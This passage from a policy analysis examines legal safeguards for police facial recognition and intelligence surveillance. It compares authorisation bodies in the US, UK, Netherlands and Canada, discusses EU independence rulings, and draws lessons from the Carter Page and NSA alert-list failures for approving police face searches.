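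EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, an analysis by a European network of digital rights groups, describes two ways for police to run a search. In the standard procedure, police send a picture to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences, where two experts must independently agree on a match. For minor offences and identity checks, police can instead connect directly to the institute's system, which compares the picture with templates taken from identity cards, passports and driving licences and returns the five closest matches. The police then choose among these, which is a weaker check against error than agreement between two experts. If the system always returns five matches, as this description suggests, a search for someone who is not in the register returns five wrong people.

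None of the AI Act's three exceptions could justify a live search for someone who attended a march, so the dispute is over whether these searches are live. A short delay does not exempt a search from the ban. The delay must be significant, and under the Commission's guidelines it is significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them.

EDRi argues that police who film a march, and already have a direct connection to the database, could identify a participant while the march is still going on. Nothing in the Hungarian law makes them wait. This establishes what the law permits, not that police worked this way, and EDRi had asked them for the facts in a freedom of information request. A government could reply that officers choose one still picture and submit it, which is how a retrospective search works. That seems a weak answer if the choice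 takes seconds, because the effect on the person is the same. The Commission's test also fits a moving crowd badly, because ten minutes after the recording a marcher may have left that spot and be two streets away.

A second argument against applying the ban is that Article 5 concerns criminal offences, while Hungary classes attendance at a banned assembly as a minor offence. EDRi replies that EU courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its national label, and that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison. If the government were right on this point, people suspected of trivial offences would have less protection from live facial recognition than people suspected of murder.

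Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 despite the ban. The police later announced that they would not act against people for attending, but this came too late for anyone who had stayed at home for fear of the cameras.

According to McLaughlin, an Irish parliamentary committee proposed a fixed delay between recording and searching in 2024. If the law set the delay at 24 hours, police who wanted to search sooner would have to meet the conditions for live use. They would therefore be unable to search within 24 hours in cases such as a street robbery where the suspect is still nearby but the offence is not on the AI Act's list of serious crimes.

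A delay before police can search recorded images would not protect a marcher from a search the following week. ICCL's *European Parliament strengthens protection of citizens' fundamental rights in AI Act vote* cites a warning from the parliament's research service that persistent tracking through recorded images is a risk "at least equivalent" to that of live use. To protect people at demonstrations, the law would also need to limit retrospective searches to offences above a minimum seriousness. Police would then have to identify minor offenders without the software, as they did before.

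### Private cameras in New Orleans

In 2022 the New Orleans city council allowed police to use face recognition to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general surveillance tool. Trained examiners at a state centre had to run the searches, and the police had to report their use to the council.

The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a non-profit that runs a network of private crime cameras in the city. Its software compared passing faces with a watchlist and notified officers of possible matches through a phone app. The newspaper linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences. None of these cases appeared in the department's reports to the council. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had suspended the automatic alerts in April while the department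 checked whether they were lawful.

Unlike officers' unofficial use of Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, this was a standing arrangement. The police could argue that they had not used face recognition and had only received tips from a private group, as they might from a shopkeeper. A single tip of that kind is ordinary police work, but two years of automatic tips gave the police the benefit of a live system without any of the conditions the council had set.

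In Europe, EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) argues that the Act already prohibits remote biometric identification by anyone other than the police. The Commission's later guidelines, however, leave shops that scan their own customers outside the ban. The Act defines law enforcement to include work done on behalf of the police, which would cover a non-profit that scans crowds at their request. A group that scanned crowds on its own initiative and then offered its alerts to the police would be harder to bring under the ban, although data protection law might stop it.

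The law could treat receiving the results of a search as using the system. Police could still act on a single unexpected tip if they recorded it and told the regulator within a day, but a regular supply of alerts would need the same approval as their own cameras. Police would miss some arrests, but an emergency provision like the AI Act's would let them accept an urgent alert at once and ask for approval afterwards. They could have used it when ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail in May 2025 and Project NOLA's cameras helped police find one of them within hours. It would have been harder to justify alerts for people wanted for minor offences, which the council had not meant to allow.

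## Authorisation before use: courts, commissioners and their tests

Most of these repairs would send more requests to someone who can refuse them. Intelligence agencies have worked that way for decades, and four countries publish enough detail to follow a request from application to decision. In the United States a judge decides alone. In Britain, the Netherlands and Canada a minister normally approves the request first, and an independent reviewer checks the minister's decision.

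### The American surveillance court

The Chief Justice chooses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts. One judge handles each application and normally hears only from the government, though the court can appoint an outside lawyer to argue a new or important legal question.

A federal officer, usually from the FBI, swears to the facts, and the attorney general approves the application before it goes to the court. The application must describe the target and the phones, accounts or places the agency wants to monitor, and explain how the agency will limit what it keeps about Americans. A senior official must also certify that ordinary investigative methods could not reasonably obtain the information. The judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist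 group. That finding about an American cannot rest solely on speech that the constitution protects. The judge has to rely on the facts in the application, and the FBI has sometimes got them wrong.

The decision binds the government, which can appeal to a higher secret court. In an emergency the attorney general can allow surveillance at once but must apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

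The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days ahead. The judge can raise questions, and the government often rewrites or withdraws the request before filing a final version. Figures for the same year therefore differ depending on whether they start from proposals or final applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) counted 254 final applications in 2025. The court approved all 250 that sought electronic surveillance, and changed the order in eight of them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* starts from the proposals. Of 257 requests, the court granted 157 as they stood and changed or refused the other 100, modifying 82, refusing 15 in part and refusing three outright.

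The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with a total of 21 in the roughly 40 years before Donald Trump took office. Part of the increase probably comes from a change in counting, because Congress did not require proposed applications to be counted until 2015, and most of the older figures leave out requests that the government dropped after the court objected.

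Orders of this kind targeted fewer than 1,000 people in 2025. When the target is a foreigner abroad, the government usually relies on Section 702 of the same statute. Under that section, the court approves categories of intelligence and rules for handling it, and the agencies choose the targets. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence.

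### The British double lock

Under the British system that the Strasbourg court ruled against in 2021, a minister approved interception warrants alone. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had already replaced that system with the "double lock". The minister still decides, but the warrant takes effect only if a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, approves it.

The agency's application describes the target and the purpose, which must be national security, serious crime or economic interests linked to national security. It explains why a less intrusive method would not work and which bystanders the surveillance might affect. The minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and the Commissioner reviews those conclusions using the principles a court uses to review a government decision.

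While the bill was in parliament, critics feared that this wording would let Commissioners stop only irrational decisions. The Commissioners rejected that reading in their 2018 guidance because it would not give people an independent safeguard, and they promised to examine necessity and proportionality more closely. That seems the right approach, but it depends on guidance that a later Commissioner could change.

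A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the organisation, to reconsider, but there is no further appeal. In urgent cases the minister can issue a warrant at once, and a Commissioner must decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day. A refusal ends the warrant, and the Commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected.

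When police want to hack a phone or computer, a chief constable usually authorises it instead of a minister, but the Commissioner must still approve. British forces therefore need outside approval to hack one suspect's phone, but can decide for themselves whether to scan every face in a shopping street.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the latest figures. The Commissioners considered 3,059 warrants for targeted interception and refused one, and considered 3,036 for targeted hacking and refused eight. Across all powers they refused 13 requests. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, most of which ended in approval after the applicant explained or revised the request. Commissioners have also encouraged agencies to brief them early on unusual applications and have offered a non-binding view, so some weak requests are never counted.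 The figures exclude the 345,567 authorisations for communications data (who contacted whom, when and where), most of which never go to a judge.

### The Dutch review board

The Dutch board, known as TIB, has three members, two with long experience in the courts and one technical expert. The civilian intelligence service (AIVD) or its military counterpart (MIVD) applies to its minister for permission. If the minister approves, the board checks whether the permission was lawful, and the service cannot start until the board agrees.

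The board applies five tests. The power must be necessary, it must not do disproportionate harm, a less intrusive power must not be enough, and the service must aim it as narrowly as possible. The request must also meet the statute's formal requirements, including a description of what the method produced if the service used it within the past year. Permission usually lasts three months, and each renewal goes through the same process. The board handles almost 100 requests a week and decides about 96% of them within a week of the minister's approval.

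In an emergency, the minister can give permission orally and the service can begin. The service must send the written request without delay, and if the board then finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy everything it gathered. Services used this route for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. In four cases, the board found that they had no good reason to claim urgency. It recorded the breach but imposed no other consequence, which gives services little reason to be careful when claiming urgency.

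The board judged 206 of 4,615 requests unlawful in 2025, or 4.5%. More than half of these failed at least partly on proportionality. The services won approval for nearly 70% of the 206 after revising them, often by narrowing the request, but the board never accepted 60. Many refusals concerned "non-targets", people whom the services do not regard as a threat but who may hold information about someone who is. The board allows such requests but demands a stronger justification. In a live face scan nearly everyone is a non-target, so a board applying the Dutch test would have to give passers-by considerable weight.

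When the services apply to renew an authorisation, the board can compare the results with what they promised. It has found that the amount of data they collect from internet cables is out of proportion to the relevant information obtained so far, and it takes this into account in its decision. Police could face the same comparison each time they apply to use live cameras again.

Since July 2024 a temporary law on investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes has let ministers appeal the board's decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, and has replaced some of the board's prior approval with supervision during operations. In May 2025 the Council of State overturned one refusal because the board had misunderstood how much data the minister meant to let the service collect. Reviewers can also wrongly refuse applications, so some right of appeal is reasonable.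 But only the minister can appeal, and the board reports that it now has to write much longer decisions, which has slowed some operations.

Under the same law, one service asked to renew an operation that had run for years, and the board expected to refuse. The board did not want the operation to stop during a possible appeal, so it contacted the service and suggested filing the request under the ordinary intelligence law instead. The service did so, and the board approved the new request and refused the original. The board disclosed all this itself and may well have been right about the security risk. Still, a reviewer becomes somewhat less neutral when it advises an applicant on how to avoid a refusal.

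### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired senior judge who works part-time, reviews authorisations for the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects signals intelligence, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). A minister, or sometimes the director of CSIS, signs the authorisation and explains in written conclusions why the activities meet the law's conditions.

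The file must contain everything the decision-maker saw, except confidential Cabinet documents. The commissioner, Simon Noël, has objected to this exception because nobody can fully judge a minister's reasoning without the papers behind it. He assesses whether the decision-maker's conclusions are reasonable, which Canadian courts take to mean justified, transparent and intelligible. Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, notes that authorisations last up to 12 months and take effect only if the commissioner approves. If waiting would defeat the purpose, the defence minister can give CSE an emergency authorisation for up to five days without the commissioner's approval.

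Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, Simon Noël, made 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year since the post began in 2019, according to his office's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026). He approved 13 authorisations in full and one in part. The partly approved authorisation listed nine classes of otherwise illegal acts that CSIS staff and sources could commit, for instance to keep their cover. Noël rejected the only new class because the minister had repeated the legal limits without explaining how they applied to the acts, and had not considered the effect on universities, the press and democratic institutions. The five-year record contains one outright refusal, in 2023.

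Noël issues few decisions because each covers a whole category of activity. He also uses approvals to obtain improvements. In 2024 CSIS asked to keep a foreign dataset for five years, but he allowed only one year because the agency had not supplied information about an earlier breach of the rules. In 2025 he pointed out that CSIS had searched another dataset so rarely in five years that its claim to need the data looked doubtful. He publishes all his decisions with the secret details removed, so outsiders can read the reasons.

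The weakness of this model is that the commissioner reviews the minister's reasons, so a badly explained authorisation fails while a well-explained one can pass even if the commissioner would have decided differently. Germany chose fuller control after its Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 on surveillance of foreigners abroad. Its Independent Control Council, whose deciding members come from the highest federal courts, examines for itself whether planned surveillance is lawful. The AI Act also requires the authority approving live face recognition to judge the evidence directly, so the American and German models are closer to it than the Canadian one.

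### What a refusal rate measures

| Body and year | Requests | Refused outright | Other changes or objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, 2025 | 257 proposals | 3 (1.2%) | 82 modified, 15 refused in part |
| UK Judicial Commissioners, 2024, targeted interception and hacking | 6,095 | 9 (0.15%) | 93 requests for more information, across all powers |
| Dutch review board, 2025 | 4,615 | 206 (4.5%) | 60 (1.3%) never approved after revision |
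| Canadian commissioner, 2025 | 14 | 0 | 1 approved in part |

Critics have long called such bodies rubber stamps because of their low refusal rates. The UK's IPCO, in its *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*, instead attributes the small number of refusals to careful preparation by applicants and rigorous scrutiny by Commissioners. Either explanation is consistent with a low refusal rate, so the rate alone is not enough to determine which is correct.

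The Dutch experience gives some support to the official explanation. The refusal rate rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, and the board traced part of the rise to carelessness, such as missing information or an incomplete description of a method. Such errors accounted for just over a quarter of AIVD's refusals and about 15% of MIVD's. The board linked them partly to AIVD's decision to do less legal checking of its own requests. If applicants who take less care get more refusals, a low rate can reflect good preparation. This inference holds only if the reviewer reads closely enough to distinguish careful requests from careless ones, and the British figures contain no similar evidence.

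Counting changes to police face recognition requests would be more useful than counting refusals. A country could truthfully report no refusals under the AI Act even if the police withdrew a weak request after a call from a judge's clerk. Authorities should count each request as the police first submitted it, and record whether the reviewer narrowed the area, shortened the period or asked for more evidence.

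### What "independent" means in EU law

The AI Act requires the authority that approves live searches to be independent, but does not define independence. The EU's Court of Justice has defined it in cases about access to phone and internet records. The court has not yet ruled on face recognition, but its reasoning should carry over fairly well because it concerns the reviewer's position, not the kind of data.

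*Prokuratuur* (C-746/18) concerned an Estonian woman who received a two-year sentence, mainly for thefts of modest value. Part of the evidence came from phone records that the prosecutor's office had allowed investigators to obtain. In March 2021 the court held that whoever reviews such a request must be a third party in relation to the authority making it. In a criminal case the reviewer must also have no role in the investigation and be neutral between the parties. Estonian law obliged prosecutors to look for evidence in the suspect's favour too, but the court found this insufficient because the same office directed the investigation and could go on to prosecute. It also held that a later check by a judge cannot replace prior review, which is meant to prevent unjustified access.

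The Irish murder case that limited the meaning of national security (C-140/20) also dealt with whether police can authorise their own access to data. A senior police officer decided on requests for phone records, with help from a specialised police unit that had some autonomy. The court ruled in April 2022 that a police officer is not a third party in relation to the police, whatever unit assists. A force that approves its own searches, as British forces do for face recognition, would fail this test.

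In C-470/21, La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group behind the 2020 case on national security, challenged a public authority that sends warnings to people who share copyrighted works online. The authority asks internet providers to name the subscribers behind very large numbers of internet addresses. In 2024 the full court decided that the authority could get the names without prior review, provided that providers store the different kinds of data strictly apart, so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a subscriber's private life.

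That changes at the last stage, when the authority has already warned someone twice and may refer the case to prosecutors. Linking the person's name to the titles of the works again could then reveal a good deal about them, such as their political or sexual interests. A court or independent body must approve that step in advance, and the review cannot be entirely automated. EU law therefore does not demand the same scrutiny for every request in a large system. The comparison with face recognition is limited, however, because the 2024 case concerned names attached to internet addresses, while a face search processes biometric data, which EU law protects more strictly from the start.

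These rulings might also fill the gap in Article 26(10), which does not expressly require the authority that approves searches of recorded images to be independent. The court based its independence requirement on the need to limit interference with fundamental rights to what is strictly necessary. A defendant could argue that the same need applies when police track a suspect through a month of station video.

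### Can a Swedish prosecutor approve a face search?

Swedish courts authorise live searches in criminal investigations, which fits *Prokuratuur* well. Preventive searches and searches for convicted people may not fit it, because a prosecutor alone approves them.

The government has a respectable case for letting prosecutors give approval. The Estonian prosecutors failed the independence test because they directed the investigation, whereas in Sweden the police carry out preventive intelligence work without prosecutors. When police look for a convicted person, the trial is already over. According to the Justitieutskottet report, the government also cites prosecutors' existing role in approving access to communications data for intelligence work as evidence that they are independent of the police. The AI Act's wording supports the government too, because it accepts approval by a "judicial authority",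 a term that can be wider than a court. In a 2019 case on a Swedish arrest warrant, the Court of Justice proceeded on the basis that the prosecutors who issue such warrants are independent of the government.

However, independence from ministers does not guarantee neutrality towards the police, and the deciding issue in *Prokuratuur* was neutrality. If a preventive search leads to an arrest, the prosecution service takes over the case. The act published by Svensk författningssamling does not stop the prosecutor who approved the search from directing the investigation that follows. The same prosecutor might already be investigating other members of the suspect's gang. The prosecution service is not neutral in a search for a convicted person either, since it obtained the conviction.

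In *Promemorian (Ds 2025:7) Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), Sweden's prosecution authority, Åklagarmyndigheten, welcomed the draft law but saw no reason to split the decisions between prosecutors and courts. It wanted the same kind of body to decide on every permit.

The rule for preventive searches looks vulnerable, though a court could reasonably uphold it if the approving prosecutor had no connection with the case before or after giving approval. The government's argument about speed is weak, because the emergency rule already lets police start without a permit. Its argument that ordinary courts know little about intelligence work is stronger. The Netherlands addressed that problem by putting former judges and a technical expert on one specialised board, which would cost Sweden more than using prosecutors who are already on call. It would be cheaper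 to have a separate group of prosecutors decide on permits and bar them from any resulting case. That would address the conflict of interest in the individual case, but the Court of Justice might still object that the same authority issues the permit and prosecutes.

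## Where prior authorisation failed

Independence alone did not prevent the two best-documented failures of prior approval, which both happened in the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges take no part in investigations and can refuse any request. In one case, the FBI left out facts that weakened its case for surveillance. In the other, the court approved a surveillance system that worked differently from the description it had received.

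### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI was investigating whether people in Donald Trump's election campaign were coordinating with Russia. It wanted to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, but in August government lawyers thought the evidence too thin. On 19 September the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links with Russia. They went back to the lawyers the same day, and the court issued an order on 21 October. It renewed the order three times, so the surveillance lasted about 11 months. A different judge considered each application.

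The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later reviewed more than a million documents. Its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists at least 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told it about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. Among other omissions, the FBI cited those dealings as evidence against him without telling the court that he had reported them. The lawyer who drafted the application had asked the case agent about Page's relationship with the agency. The agent replied that it was old and outside the scope of the case, although the FBI already had the agency's account, which contradicted that. In 2017 a supervisor wanted a definite answer about the relationship before signing the last renewal.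 An FBI lawyer obtained an email from the agency, inserted the words "not a source" and passed it on. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

The applications also overstated Steele's reliability. They described his earlier reports as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", but the FBI had corroborated only some of them and no prosecutor had used any in court. When the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, the source contradicted important parts of the reports used in the applications. In the last two renewals, the FBI told the court that the source had been "truthful and cooperative" but left out the contradictions.

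More senior officials than usual reviewed the first application, including the deputy attorney general, but this did not help because they all read the same incomplete account. The inspector general found no evidence that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone, or that political bias had led the FBI to seek the order, but he did not get satisfactory explanations for the missing facts. Some agents said they had not thought those facts significant.

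In a one-sided hearing, the people who want the order also decide which facts matter. Page could have told the judge about his work with the other agency, but he did not know about the hearing. Prosecutors never charged him, so no defence lawyer could challenge the order afterwards. The Justice Department later conceded to the court that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause. Police who ask to use live cameras to find a suspect could mislead a judge in the same way by leaving out an alibi.

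### Twenty-nine more applications

The FBI already had a procedure meant to prevent such errors. In 2000 the court complained about mistakes in 75 applications. From 2001 agents had to compile a "Woods file" with a document supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor had to review the file and sign a form.

To find out whether the Page case was exceptional, the inspector general's auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications to surveil Americans that the court had approved in the five years to September 2019. The FBI could not find the original files for four of them, and the auditors noted about 20 apparent problems per application in the other 25, according to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

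The FBI then checked all 29 itself, and the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them. The department considered four material, meaning they could have influenced the finding of probable cause. In one, the FBI had written that a target expressed support for an organisation but left out evidence that the person said so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. Most of the rest were smaller, such as wrong dates and misquotations. When the FBI went through its files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

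The department concluded that none of the errors had affected the court's findings of probable cause. If that is right, the court would have approved all 29 requests anyway. But the department was judging its own applications. The auditors checked only whether the files supported what the FBI had written, not whether it had left out facts, and omissions had done the most damage in the Page case. The auditors chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, so it gives no reliable error rate for other applications.

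The auditors mainly blamed weak supervision. Supervisors had signed the forms, but the files rarely contained any sign that they had checked the documents. The procedure was also narrow, because when a fact came from an informant, the agent had to show only that the application repeated the informant's words correctly, not that they were true. A record of a face search could likewise show correctly that the software reported a match above the threshold, without showing that the match was the right person.

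### The telephone alert list

In May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, in the programme that Snowden later exposed. The records showed which number had called which, and when. Almost all of them belonged to people who were not suspected of anything, so the court let analysts search only for numbers that they had specific reasons to link to certain terrorist groups.

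The NSA already had an automated "alert list" of numbers that interested its counter-terrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the incoming records with this list and flagged any contact. In January 2009 the government told the court that some numbers on the list had never met the court's condition. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued that March, 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met it, or about one in nine.

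NSA lawyers had cleared the process in 2006. Some staff thought that the condition applied only to "archived" data, so it did not cover software that checked records as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the agency could then avoid the condition by choosing where to store the records.

The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) gave the government a partial defence. The NSA had designed the system so that only approved numbers could start "contact chaining", in which software maps a number's contacts. When an unapproved number triggered an alert, analysts learned only that it might deserve a closer look. The harm to callers was therefore probably smaller than the one-in-nine figure suggests.

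Besides the alert list, a second tool had routinely searched the records with unapproved numbers since 2006. In five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also unknowingly searched the records with 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the court's test.

The court could not have noticed any of this from the documents it received. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted a report that described all 3,980 numbers then on the alert list as having passed the required checks. The lawyer asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. When a judge asked at a hearing that month, an NSA witness affirmed that the report was accurate. The NSA repeated the description in its reports to the court until December 2008. It later admitted that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design.

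Justice Department lawyers found the mistake, which had been in written reports for more than two years, when they went to the NSA for a briefing on 9 January 2009 and learned how the list worked. They asked the agency to confirm their understanding in writing, and it largely did so within five days.

The NSA's attempts to fix the problems also went badly. It changed the software in January, discovered that it had loaded the wrong list, and shut the process down. It had earlier modified the manual search tool so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the records. One analyst never installed the new version, and two others still searched with 280 unapproved numbers.

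Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA go on collecting records, but analysts needed the court's approval for each search unless someone's life was in imminent danger. In September 2009 the court gave the NSA back the power to approve numbers itself.

This is the closest precedent for police AI. Police who seek approval for a face recognition system will describe what the software does, for example that it looks for one person and deletes the faces that do not match. A judge can decide from that description whether the system would be lawful, but cannot tell whether the description is accurate. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court could not investigate breaches itself and depended on what the government reported.

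Police could also repeat the NSA's mistakes. An officer might load last week's watchlist by accident, or run a search without knowing which database the software is using. A police force may be even less able than the NSA to describe its system correctly, because it usually buys the software and only the supplier knows how it works in detail.

### Is the court a rubber stamp?

Critics called the court a rubber stamp long before these cases. It granted all 839 applications made in 1996 unchanged (Department of Justice, 1997). In 2002, it changed two of 1,228 applications and approved the rest (Department of Justice, 2003). The government appealed against those two changes and won.

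The usual reply is that the government revises or withdraws weak requests before a formal decision. The courts' own figures can be used to test this because they count requests as first proposed. The table compares the combined 2024 figures for electronic surveillance and physical searches, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, with the U.S. Department of Justice's 2025 figures for the same categories.

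| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 307 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Refused in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |

The reply is right about revision, since judges changed or refused about a quarter of the requests in 2024 and almost two-fifths in 2025. It explains less about complete withdrawals. Refusals in these figures include requests that the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant them. There were no such requests in 2024 and at most three in 2025.

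The figures count an order as modified whether the court changed the description of the target or only added a duty to report back. But they leave out cases in which a judge's questions led the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order.

Even if the court often required changes, that would not show that judges can catch a false statement. The court approved three of the four Page applications in 2017, when it refused 26 requests outright. It had also approved all 29 applications in the auditors' sample. A judge who reads carefully can see that the evidence is thin or that an order is too broad, but cannot see a fact that the FBI left out. The rubber-stamp charge therefore seems mostly wrong about how carefully the judges read, at least in recent years, and the court's real weakness is that it relies on one side for its facts.

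### What the reforms changed

Several reforms tried to make applicants more careful. Until July 2021 a manager at FBI headquarters swore to the facts, usually without knowing the case in detail. Now the agent who runs the case normally swears to them. In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which requires a sworn statement of the facts and restricts the use of material that political organisations have paid for. These rules make it easier to hold someone responsible for a false statement, but do less to help a judge recognise one. Earlier assurances had proved unreliable. FBI supervisors had signed forms for inadequate files, and the NSA's witness had vouched for a report that was wrong.

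Checks after approval seem more promising. The Justice Department already reviewed samples of applications for accuracy, but it told the FBI in advance which ones it would examine. It no longer does so, and in May 2020 it also began to look for important facts that the FBI had left out. This newer check is the one most likely to have caught the omissions in the Page case, but it takes a lot of time, so the department applies it only to a sample.

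The evidence that applications have improved is still limited. In testimony to Congress, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (Horowitz, 2023), the inspector general acknowledged progress but would not accept new procedures as proof, because the FBI had failed to follow the old ones. He asked for results from future compliance reviews and was still waiting for the FBI to show that supervisors did more than sign a form. There seems to be no error count published since then that would settle the matter.

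In 2015 Congress tried to make the hearings less one-sided by creating outside advocates, known as amici curiae, whom the court normally has to appoint for new or significant legal questions. In 2024 there were 352 applications, and the court and its appeal court made seven such appointments, so nearly all requests still go through without an advocate. An advocate who did appear in a case like Page's could challenge the legal reasoning, but would probably not know what the FBI had left out.

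In January 2020 the court also asked an advocate, David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to assess the FBI's planned reforms after the Page case, and he advised that they were insufficient. A similar adviser could question the engineers who run a police system and report to the judge before the judge approves it.

The 2024 act also requires the court's presiding judge to designate lawyers to review applications that target Americans. They give the judge a written analysis of the weaknesses and can recommend that the government supply more information. This adds critical review to ordinary cases, although the lawyers still start from the government's file. The share of requests that judges changed or refused rose in 2025, the first full year after the act. The new reviewers may partly explain the rise, but the number of requests also fell, and the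 figures do not show which changes came from the reviewers' advice.

The act also requires the court to appoint an advocate for each yearly certification under Section 702, the programme aimed at foreigners abroad, unless doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court approved the latest certification in March 2026. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the judge found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter searches of the collected data. As with the alert list, the problems were in software meant to apply the rules.

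It is hard to say whether an advocate helped to find those problems, because the government has not published the opinion. The law gave it 180 days to do so, and that deadline passed on 13 September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The opinion was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Section 702 had lapsed in June and Congress was by then debating whether to restore it, but collection continues under the March certification.

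Members of Congress may therefore have to vote before the public can read what the judge found wrong. The delay was possible because the intelligence director's office, part of the government the judge criticised, controls the release. A body that approves police searches should be able to publish its own decisions, as Canada's Intelligence Commissioner does.

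## Authorising face recognition: what to ask, and how to handle the volume

In England and Wales, a police superintendent approves each deployment of live facial recognition and records the decision in writing. In an emergency, such as an imminent threat to life, a force may let an inspector approve it. A superintendent must then hear about it as soon as practicable and decide whether the deployment continues. These rules, which the Home Office described in its consultation paper, come from guidance by the College of Policing, the professional body for officers, not from a statute.

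The superintendent also approves the watchlist, though not person by person. Computer Weekly reported that Lindsey Chiswick, then the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that staff build the lists from the crime types attached to people's custody images, then take them to the authorising officer.

The watchlists don't look tailored to each operation. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) cites Met records showing that every deployment in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people. The size hardly changed between Woolwich and Wembley, on opposite sides of London. Liberty's journalists also found that forces had put hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on watchlists, and that the police could not say exactly how many or why.

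For recorded images, trained operators in each force search the custody database. Passport and immigration photographs are harder to reach, because Home Office staff run those searches for the police and must be satisfied that the search is likely to work, that the police have exhausted less intrusive options, and that the purpose is serious crime, national security or the protection of life. This is the nearest thing to outside approval in the present system, but the Home Office is also responsible for policing, so it is hardly neutral about what the police need.

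### What an application should state

An outside reviewer would need a written application with facts specific enough to check, both before the deployment and against the results. For a live deployment it could look like this:

| Subject | What the police should state |
|---|---|
| People sought | The target, or the rule for putting people on the watchlist, with their offences, the number of children, and the source of the photographs |
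| Place | The area the cameras cover, the ways around it, nearby schools, hospitals and places of worship, and earlier deployments there |
| Hours | Start and finish, and the expected number of passers-by |
| Software | Product, version and match threshold |
| Expected results | The likely number of true and false alerts, calculated from an independent test |
| Need | The reasons for thinking that the people sought will pass, and any facts that point the other way |
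| Alternatives | What else the police have tried or considered, and why it is not enough |
| Deletion | How long the police will keep templates, alerts and video |

The source of the photographs matters because the police should not hold some of them. Liberty points out that custody images of people who were never charged remain on the Police National Database, years after the police should have deleted them. It would also require a stronger reason for using pictures from social media or doorbell cameras than for using custody photographs.

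Police forces tend to give too little detail about deletion. According to *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026), the Met deletes biometric data from a live deployment immediately or within 24 hours, but keeps the video for 31 days. During that time, police could run a retrospective search on the video to identify people in the crowd, so the approval should specify whether this is allowed.

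The list includes facts that weaken the police's case because, in the Carter Page case, the FBI's omissions did the most damage. A reviewer still cannot see what the police leave out, but an officer who has to fill in a box headed "contrary evidence" cannot claim that nobody asked for it.

A retrospective search needs a much shorter form. The reviewer mainly has to know the offence, the image and how the police obtained it, the database, the threshold, and how many candidates the software will return.

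### How many false alerts to expect

Police are least used to filling in the line about expected results, but the arithmetic is easy. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the live system used by the Met and South Wales Police for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. Volunteers walked past the cameras, so he knew who was there. At a match threshold of 0.60, the software caught 89% of people who were on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 people who were not on it. With 1,000 faces, the rate was one in 60,000.

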